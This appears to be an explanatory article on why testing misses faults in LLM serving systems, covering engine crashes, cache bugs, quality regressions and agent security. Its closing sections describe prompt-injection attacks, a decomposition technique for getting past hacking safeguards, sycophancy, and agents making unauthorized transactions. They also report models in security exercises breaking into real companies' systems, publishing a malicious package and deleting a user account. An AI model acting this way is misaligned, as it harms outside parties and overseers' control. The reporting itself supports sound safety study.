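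This slowdown came from extra work on the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor, whereas Wang and colleagues had slowed other users by filling the cache. The CPU runs an engine's control loop, which sends the GPU instructions at each step. Zhao and colleagues traced the operating system's activity during a similar run and found that the triggering request greatly increased the CPU's work at each step. The operating system kept interrupting the loop, and the GPU sat idle between steps.

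Fair queueing would not have helped much, since the scheduler cannot switch between customers' requests while its own loop is not running. A quota on tokens or cache memory might not help either, because neither measures CPU work. The operator would instead need to find out which request settings make a step take a lot of CPU time and limit those settings. Monitoring for high GPU use is also unlikely to catch this fault, because the GPU looks underused while customers wait.

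### Valid requests that crash a server together

GRIEF found the SGLang crash in about two minutes, after fewer than 200 traces. The server was using LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to different tasks or customers. The trace that caused the crash contained 53 events and combined four kinds of pressure. SGLang handled each kind alone without trouble, but together they made the scheduler's list of active adapters differ from the set SGLang had loaded. An internal check then detected an impossible batch and stopped the server.

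The crash came some time after the requests that caused it. In between, the server answered other requests successfully, so the last entries in its log looked normal. Replaying only the last few requests would probably not have reproduced the crash. With the complete trace, Zhao and colleagues could crash a newly started server in about ten seconds. Operators who never use a fuzzer could still log when each request arrived, its length, which adapter it used and when it ended. Such a log would help engineers reconstruct this kind of failure, even without the customers' text.

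vLLM had a similar weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database from July 2026, describes a crash that involved several requests and speculative decoding, the feature that guesses tokens ahead. The combination could make vLLM produce a token number just outside the model's vocabulary. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens numbered from 0, for instance, there is no token 50,000. vLLM later used the invalid number in a calculation, and the part of the engine that runs the model crashed, ending every customer's request. Version 0.24.0 fixed the flaw.

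Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and lists three of the company's AI products that include vLLM. Red Hat advises operators to let only trusted clients reach the engine over the network until they install the fix. It calls the requests malformed, whereas NVD describes them as valid to the front end. If NVD is right, checking each request on arrival, the obvious fix for single-request crashes, would not have prevented this crash, because the invalid number arose inside the engine.

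### Faults that produce no symptom

GRIEF detects faults mainly through their effects, so it can miss one that has not yet done visible harm. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to close this gap with a tool that checks every use of the KV cache. For each block, the tool records which requests may read or write it and which entries contain data written since the engine last assigned the block. It immediately reports any attempt to use another request's block or to read an entry that has not been written since that assignment.

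Cheong and colleagues tested KVGuard on 29 cache bugs that developers had already fixed in vLLM and SGLang. It detected all of them, although most produced no visible symptom in the replays. Among those that did, one vLLM bug made requests use another request's cache block 276 times in each run, and 30 of 64 answers differed from those of the repaired version.

KVGuard also found eight new faults, three in vLLM and five in SGLang. One left a request waiting forever even though there was free memory. Two others were harmless because the GPU code ignored the invalid entries, but a later update to that code could have made them cause wrong answers, and developers would have had good reason to blame the update.

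Of the 37 old and new faults, 23 were detectable only in the tables that the GPU uses or when the GPU accessed the cache. The cache events that GRIEF monitors do not cover these steps, which suggests that its campaigns missed some faults. Cheong and colleagues propose using the two tools together, with GRIEF generating the traffic and KVGuard checking the memory. This could also help with the dispute over CVE-2026-7141, which is not among the 37 faults, because KVGuard should report a read of leftover data but not a rounding difference.

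These checks slow the engine down. On a model with 14 billion parameters, KVGuard increased the time per output token by an average of 3% in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang. With long prompts on a model with one billion parameters, generation took up to 10.8 times as long. Cheong and colleagues therefore recommend KVGuard mainly for testing before a release and for investigating incidents, though an operator could also run it on a small share of live traffic.

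### Does this apply to large fleets?

Zhao and colleagues tested only servers they ran themselves and did not test systems spread over many machines. A large provider usually runs many copies of an engine and limits what each customer can send. One client could then starve only the customers on the same copy, unless its requests moved from copy to copy. Some providers also use their own engines, which may not have these bugs.

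The use of a small model also affects the results. A large model takes longer over each step, so the same extra CPU work slows it by a smaller proportion. KVGuard's checks, which also add CPU work, made the one-billion-parameter model up to 3.7 times slower on ordinary conversations but slowed the 14-billion-parameter model by at most 14%. The 1,550-fold delay would therefore probably be a smaller multiple on a large model, but customers would still wait many seconds if the CPU work does not depend on the model's size.

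In other ways, a fleet is more exposed than one test server. Suppose an engine performs 50 steps a second and a fault is triggered by a coincidence that happens once in a billion steps. A tester who runs random traffic on one server for eight hours has about a 1 in 700 chance of seeing the fault. It would occur about four times a day across a fleet of 1,000 such servers. GRIEF triggered a crash in two minutes, which shows that a directed search can find a rare combination much sooner than random traffic would.

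Some operators of server fleets connect their engines to a common store of cached keys and values, so that one machine can reuse what another has computed. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, found that such stores could match requests by their text while ignoring differences in the models that processed it. A machine could then load data produced by a different adapter or an older version of the model, even with no attacker involved and both machines working correctly.

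In one experiment, the accuracy of a model that judged short reviews fell from 94% to 64% when it reused data from another adapter. Song and colleagues had trained the two adapters to give opposite answers, so this is close to a worst case. When the machines differed only in how precisely they stored the model's weights, the wording of answers often changed but accuracy did not fall significantly.

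Routing affects how often these mix-ups happen. On a test fleet of four machines, 10% of 600 requests loaded data from a differently configured machine when a load balancer spread the traffic evenly. This almost never happened when related requests kept going to the same machine. A newly started machine is at particular risk because its own cache is empty and it relies on the common store from its first request. Operators start new machines during updates and surges in demand, and fuzzing one long-running server would not cover either situation. Song and colleagues prevented the mix-ups by adding the adapter, model version and other settings to the label the store uses for each item. This caused no measurable delay when machines reused stored data.

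## Why do drops in answer quality escape testing?

Most drops in answer quality escape testing because they affect only some requests, or only certain ways of using the product, and the tests mainly cover other cases. OpenAI and Anthropic described several such drops in detail between May 2025 and April 2026. Neither company blamed an attacker, and a security audit would probably have missed most of the faults.

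### Three bugs in Claude at the same time

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The complaints resembled the usual mix of feedback, so the company did not start investigating until late August. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the cause was three separate bugs in the software and settings that served the models.

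From August 5, one bug made the router send about 0.8% of ordinary requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which the company was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens. These requests got worse answers, though the company did not explain why. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

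A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. If the router had misrouted 0.8% of requests at random, a person who sent 50 requests would have had a one in three chance of at least one bad answer. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other.

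A security auditor reviewing the routing rules might have asked whether a short request could reach the long-prompt servers. But the auditor would have had little reason to look for this mistake or rank it highly, because it gave an attacker no obvious advantage. A better check would have been to send the same questions directly to each group of servers and compare the results, because questions sent through the normal entry point would have reached the wrong servers less than once in a hundred tries.

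Another bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic undid the change.

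Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Such a test takes little compute and would probably have exposed this bug during a canary release, although it would miss a wrong English word produced by the same fault. The company was already releasing changes to small canary groups, but these releases can reveal a fault only if engineers measure something the fault changes.

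### A workaround that hid a compiler bug

The remaining bug involved a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Before Claude's software draws the next token at random, it discards the very unlikely candidates. To do so it has to rank the tokens by probability, and on TPUs those probabilities sit on several chips. The fault developed over about nine months:

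1. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format. To save time, the compiler converted some of the later operations to a more precise 32-bit format.
2. Different parts of the calculation could then disagree about which token was the most probable. Sometimes that token dropped out of the candidates altogether.
3. In December 2024, engineers noticed tokens disappearing at temperature zero, the setting at which the software should always take the most probable token. They added a workaround.
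4. In August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch in precision. Believing that they had fixed the underlying cause, they also removed the workaround.
5. This exposed a different bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this too.

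Suppose a model is completing "two plus two is" and gives "four" a probability of 98%. If "four" drops out of the candidates, the software has to choose a word from the remaining 2%, and the answer will be wrong however good the model is.

The bug was hard to reproduce because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after users described similar problems. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution. They also switched to an exact method of ranking tokens, which turned out to slow the models much less than it once had.

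Reading the code would not have been enough to catch this. An auditor would have seen a sensible repair and the removal of a patch that no longer seemed necessary. The same operation also gave correct results on an ordinary processor. The most promising check would have been a form of fuzzing that can find faults even when nothing crashes. It would run many inputs through both the fast method and a slow, exact one on the real chips, at many batch sizes, and report any large difference.

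### Why the investigation took weeks

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers had tried the models by hand. The benchmarks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray character breaks a line of code, the model may correct it. A benchmark that scores only the final program counts this as a success, even though the user waited longer and saw garbled output.

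Anthropic also said that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, in which a small drop in quality is hard to distinguish from chance. Its privacy controls further slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. A security auditor would normally approve of such controls, but here they somewhat reduced reliability while protecting confidentiality. Anthropic has promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening the controls.

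Three bugs were active on different platforms, so the reports did not show a single cause. Engineers knew that complaints had jumped on August 29 but did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to load balancing. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

OpenAI had some success comparing hardware a few weeks later, when users complained about its programming tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large fault. Evaluations on each type of machine showed that some older hardware did slightly worse, and the team removed it. A bug in the code that forces answers into a required format also made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. An improved feedback command helped a great deal, because engineers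 could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it.

### When the model is fine and the product is not

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems to three changes to the product. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark run through it would not have detected them.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting, some requests took so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave only slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. A security audit would have helped little, since the software did what its developers intended. A gradual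 release with separate results for difficult tasks might have revealed the problem sooner.

The second problem was an ordinary programming mistake. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can later see why it made each change. On March 26, Anthropic released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The deletions also prevented the service from reusing cached text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly early.

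Several code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product failed to catch this bug. Most tests start a new session and finish quickly, so they never reach the one-hour mark that triggers the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. The right test would have used the whole product to start a task, move the clock forward by more than an hour, continue for several turns and check that the reasoning was still there.

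A code audit had a better chance of finding this fault than any of the others. Anthropic later gave two of its models the faulty change and the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A reviewer could therefore have found the mistake by reading the code, but only by tracing it from one part of the system to another. A security auditor with limited time might not have chosen to review this feature, because the deletions gave an outsider no access to anything.

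On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing the product's instructions one line at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

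Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to these instructions. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets. OpenAI's Codex team had taken the same step the previous autumn.

### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the model itself. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later because the new model was "overly flattering or agreeable", as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put it. The model also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions, which could be dangerous for someone in distress.

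OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests. The developers had combined several changes that each seemed beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

The standard evaluations looked good, but none that were required for a release measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This was much like a canary release, but success was measured partly by the users' approval, which flattery tends to raise. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway, and later called that decision wrong.

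The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. An audit with the same focus would have missed the model's flattery, because the people at risk were ordinary users asking for advice. Red teamers could have found it if asked to play a person with a bad plan and see whether the model approved. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

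### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A tester can check whether an update has made answers worse by sending the same prompts before and after it, but any differences may not come from the update. Even at temperature zero, where the model does not choose tokens at random, the rounding differences that GRIEF filters out can alter the answers when nothing else has changed.

These differences arise because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8 and then adds 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

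A GPU adds up thousands of products for each token, and how they are grouped depends partly on the batch size, which changes with how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this changing batch size as the main reason services' answers vary at temperature zero. The calculation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but customers can't control who shares their batch.

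Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are correct, but the answers differ more after that point.

Rounding changes a token only when the top two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a small model processing prompts alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 changed, and in each case the top candidate had been at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Batching had no effect on 512-token prompts at any batch size they tried, but with 384-token prompts and a batch of 8 or 16, it altered the gap between the top two scores in more than half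 of the steps. A tester who tried only the longer prompts would have wrongly concluded that the system was perfectly repeatable.

Rare changes can still have large effects on reasoning models, because their answers are long. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models in 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these configurations. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the model's accuracy varied by about 1 point.

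A batch-invariant mode like vLLM's removes this variation by always adding numbers in the same order, but it slows the server. In Thinking Machines' test, the time to produce 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a larger slowdown in the SGLang engine. A server with 11 requests produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode but 415 when one of the requests required a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slower calculations. Doing all the arithmetic in 32-bit numbers also nearly eliminates the variation but takes roughly twice the memory and computing power.

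LLM-42 reduces the overhead of producing repeatable answers by generating tokens as usual and then checking them in groups of fixed size. If a token fails the check, the system goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there. Only requests that need a repeatable answer are checked, and more than half of those never have to go back.

Repeatable answers make testing much easier, because any difference after an update that should not affect the output is evidence of a fault. A provider could limit the expense by making answers repeatable only on a few test servers, but those servers would then run different code from the public ones. The bug in approximate top-k appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a test mode that replaced this shortcut could have hidden it, as the old workaround did. Providers therefore still need statistics to test the normal mode, where answers vary.

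### How many questions does it take to notice a fall?

Suppose an insurer uses an LLM service to sort claim letters, and an update lowers the share it sorts correctly from 80% to 77%. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting this drop and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

The most efficient method is to give both versions the same letters and look only at those on which one version is right and the other wrong. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted a test from 1947 for this purpose. Their formula for the chance of detecting a fall implies that

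questions needed ≈ *p* × (1.645 + 0.842)² / *d*²,

where *d* is the fall in accuracy and *p* is the share of questions whose marks change in either direction. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If *d* is 0.03 and *p* is 0.10, the insurer needs about 690 letters.

Of those 690 letters, about 45 would change from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, the 69 changes should split roughly evenly, and 42 or more would go from right to wrong by chance less than 5% of the time. If the insurer used different letters for each version, it would need about 2,300 for each, because some batches of letters are easier than others. The insurer can save the old version's results in advance, so it can make the comparison even if that version is no longer available.

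The required number grows quickly as the fall gets smaller, which helps explain why routing errors are so hard to detect. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. For illustration, suppose they were correct 10 percentage points less often and 20% of their marks changed, while rounding alone changes 3% of marks on healthy servers.

| What the tester measures | Average fall (points) | Marks that change | Questions needed |
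|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty servers directly | 10 | 20% | about 125 |
| All traffic, 16% of it misrouted | 1.6 | 5.7% | about 1,400 |
| All traffic, 0.8% of it misrouted | 0.08 | 3.1% | about 300,000 |

Testing each group of servers separately is therefore far more efficient than testing the service as a whole. For the same reason, engineers running a canary release should compare the canary servers with the others instead of waiting for the overall average to change.

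These figures are optimistic if the questions resemble each other, such as ten questions about the same letter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping can make the true uncertainty about three times as large as a simple calculation gives. Matching the expected precision would then take about nine times as many questions. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce more than one a day on average. To limit false alarms to one in a thousand tests, or about one every six weeks, the insurer would need roughly 1,700 letters per test instead of 690.

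Tests can still detect small drops in quality. Kübler and colleagues tested a Llama model on about 25,000 questions before and after storing its KV cache in a more compact format. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but chance alone would produce a drop that large in only about 2 of 100,000 tests. Repeating the original test or changing the hardware changed between 1.3% and 2.8% of the marks without making the model significantly worse. The compact version that lost accuracy changed 9.0% of the marks, but another compact version changed 8.7% with no measurable loss of accuracy. Testers therefore need to know which answers got worse, not just how many changed.

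Customers who only want to know whether a service has changed can also monitor it cheaply from outside. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, and customers can track these over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. At the prices they assumed, this costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $332 for hourly tests on a small benchmark. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace reported probabilities.

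In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost tied. Rounding can alter the answer to such a prompt, and even a slight change to the model changes the two tokens' relative probabilities. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, and eight changed. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a Mistral model with a different one.

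Neither method can distinguish an improvement from a decline. They would also have missed the Claude Code problems, which arose outside the API. A few requests an hour would seldom have reached the servers that were mishandling 0.8% of Sonnet 4's traffic.

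## Can security testing predict what a model will do with hostile input or real permissions?

Security testing can establish fairly reliably what a model is able to do, because its permissions are settings that testers can check. Predicting what the model will do is much harder, because testers can only run it many times in situations they have thought of and count how often it goes wrong. That count depends heavily on the situation and on how many tries an attacker gets.

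This matters most for agents, which are models that can take actions such as opening web pages, running code or sending email. Suppose an insurer's agent reads claim letters and pays small claims, and it pays a stranger $9,000. The letter may have contained instructions that the model followed as if the insurer had written them, which is prompt injection. Or the model may have misread $90.00 as $9,000, with no attacker involved. In either case, the agent had permission to pay $9,000 when its job never required more than $500. A $500 limit would have kept the insurer's loss to at most that amount.

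### Why filters don't settle prompt injection

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarize a lentil soup recipe. The recipe's author has hidden a sentence in the page asking any AI that reads it to finish with a verse about pigeons, and the summary ends with one. If the hidden sentence instead asked the assistant to forward the user's email, the same weakness would lead to theft.

Many ordinary bugs disappear once a program checks its input. A length check would have prevented vLLM's wrong-shape crash. No comparable check exists for hostile text, because the model receives the user's request and the web page as one sequence of tokens. Applications put markers between the two. They can also remove forged markers from untrusted text, which one of the 25 projects that Ada Logics audited had failed to do. Removing forged markers would not stop the sentence about pigeons, which works without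 one.

Filtering out sentences that seem to give orders to an AI is unreliable, because attackers can reword them endlessly and harmless documents, such as recipes, are also full of instructions. If a colleague emails "please send the March invoice to accounts", the user may well want the agent to do it. Whether the agent should obey depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user wanted, which a filter usually cannot determine from the words.

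Developers therefore also train models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. This has worked better for attacks typed directly into a chat than for those hidden in other material. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in content an agent processed. An agent that reads strangers' letters or web pages mainly faces hidden attacks.

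### How the number of attempts changes the result

To test an agent, researchers set up a scenario, such as an inbox in which one message contains hostile instructions, and give the agent an ordinary task. The attack succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action, such as sending private data to the attacker. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, collects such attacks through its indirect prompt injection (IPI) Arena, where people compete to hijack agents.

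The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it tested the model, includes results on 1,810 attacks from the arena, covering coding, computer use and other tools. An attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table combines these figures with results for several of Anthropic's models, reported by VentureBeat and by The Decoder, including in its article *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

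| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan attacks | not given | 27.0% within 15 |
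| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attacks | not given | 8.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan attacks | not given | 2.0% within 15 |

The three results for Opus 4.6 show how little we can learn about a model from a single number. The model withstood every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when it worked through a graphical interface, attackers who kept trying succeeded in most cases. The coding result alone would have badly misled a company that planned to let the model operate a web browser.

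Testers also can't calculate the success rate of many attempts from the success rate of one. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one attack would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and more than 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are evidently much easier to attack than others, so testers have to measure repeated attempts directly.

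Published rates also differ in what they count. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which at least one does. The 31.5% is the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8, and added safeguards reduced it to 0.5%. For the newer Opus 5, the rate was 3.7% without the added protection and zero with it, according to The Decoder. One layer of that protection scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. A customer who connects the same model to a browser without those layers should expect the unprotected rate.

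Test results also depend on who writes the attacks. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming program, and also uses it for internal injection tests. On those tests, the failure rate for hidden attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell only about threefold. The two tests count failures differently, but the outside attacks are probably a better guide to what a stranger could do.

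People can also find attacks that a fixed collection does not include. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to try to get past the safeguards that stop its Fable 5.1 model from helping with hacking. The testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. They found no method that worked across all the tasks, but in ten sessions they split a forbidden task into requests that each looked harmless and that Anthropic's policy allowed. Four of those sessions led to a working attack with the help of a weaker model. The test gives some idea of what a skilled attacker could achieve in two weeks of work, but it does not show what one could achieve in a year.

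### When the model's output becomes the hostile input

Some attacks harm a system only because ordinary software trusts the model's output. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five security researchers read the descriptions, demonstrations and repairs, and judged that 116 of the vulnerabilities concerned software built around language models and that an attacker needed the model itself to exploit 41 of those. The other 75 were ordinary flaws, such as a program that let a user write files to the wrong folder.

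In 20 of the 41, the program ran code or a calculation that the model had written. Langroid, a toolkit for building LLM applications, had, for example, an agent that answered questions about documents. For some questions, the model wrote a short calculation over a table, and the program evaluated it as code. An attacker could get the model to write a malicious expression instead and might then take control of the machine.

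In seven more cases, the model wrote a database query, and in another seven it chose a tool or supplied the tool's settings. In the remaining seven, programs displayed the model's output unsafely or misinterpreted its format. One of these was in the part of vLLM that reads a model's requests to use tools.

An auditor can find such flaws without predicting what the model will write, by assuming it might write anything and tracing where the text goes. Input checks, though unreliable for the documents a model reads, work well here because a calculation over a table needs only a few operations and the program can reject everything else.

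Ma and colleagues rated 21 of the 41 flaws as critical, the highest level of severity. That is a larger share than in the other software they examined, although the paper gives two different figures for the gap. The flaws are also hard to fix. When the researchers asked AI coding agents to fix them, an average of 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. For example, a patch that blocks every calculation is secure, but it stops the patched agent from answering questions that need one.

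### Mistakes without an attacker

A model can also do the wrong thing when the input is harmless and the instruction is clear. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only about 86% when they had to be consistent.

Small differences in accuracy can become large when models are scored on consistency. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2% of the questions correctly on one try and GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8%, a gap of less than seven points. On the stricter measure of consistency, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%. Refusals to answer harmless questions account for about four points of that gap.

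Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Testers can find the first kind by asking each question once, but they will miss the second kind whenever the model happens to get that one try right.

Success on one version of a question also predicts success on the others less well than one might hope. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one group about spatial positions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. A tester who tried only the original wording would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

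These were single questions, answered without tools. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and some of its mistakes have effects outside the conversation. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to mix up, but each could be completed safely. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, most often an unauthorized transaction, in 18.8% of cases. GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4%.

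OpenAI then added written rules on when the agent had to ask the user for approval. The rate fell to 8.0% for Sol but only to 3.0% for Astra. Even with these rules, Astra made an unauthorized transaction in 4.3% of the cases designed to test for one. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would presumably see far fewer such errors. Still, the results show that telling a model to ask first reduces overreach but doesn't eliminate it.

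### Four tests that reached real companies

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organizations during Anthropic's own security tests. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a route open.

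The outside company that built the exercises had not said in the instructions which systems were in scope. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its public models, which is normal for such tests. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It was trying to reach the exercise's fictional target, but 15 outside systems installed the package, all apparently belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

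An unnamed research model's practice machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, tested whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then broke into someone else's neighbouring system, but stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most direct damage to production data. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, downloaded records of the company's users and deleted a user account. It had noted in its reasoning that the site was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. This happened in four separate runs, all against the same company.

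The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its practice machine unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into another organization's system.

### What an audit could have found

Several of these faults were in the set-up of the tests. An auditor could have found the open route to the internet, the missing statement of scope and the broken command for ending an exercise. The auditor would have needed to check every machine and login the model could reach, because the research model reached the internet through its practice targets. Checking only whether the model's own machine could open a public web page would not have been enough.

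Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. In July, it described the first three as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. The September assessment changed this view, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

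One experiment supports this for Mythos 5. Anthropic gave fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time, and asked whether each piece came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. When Anthropic added evidence of a real network, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns with or without that evidence. When Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

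The incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is further evidence that the open connection was only part of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorized actions.

The best a tester can do to predict a model's behavior is take more samples, and a small sample can mislead badly. In the original run, the research model stopped when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays. An auditor who had read only the original transcript would have overestimated how often the model stops.

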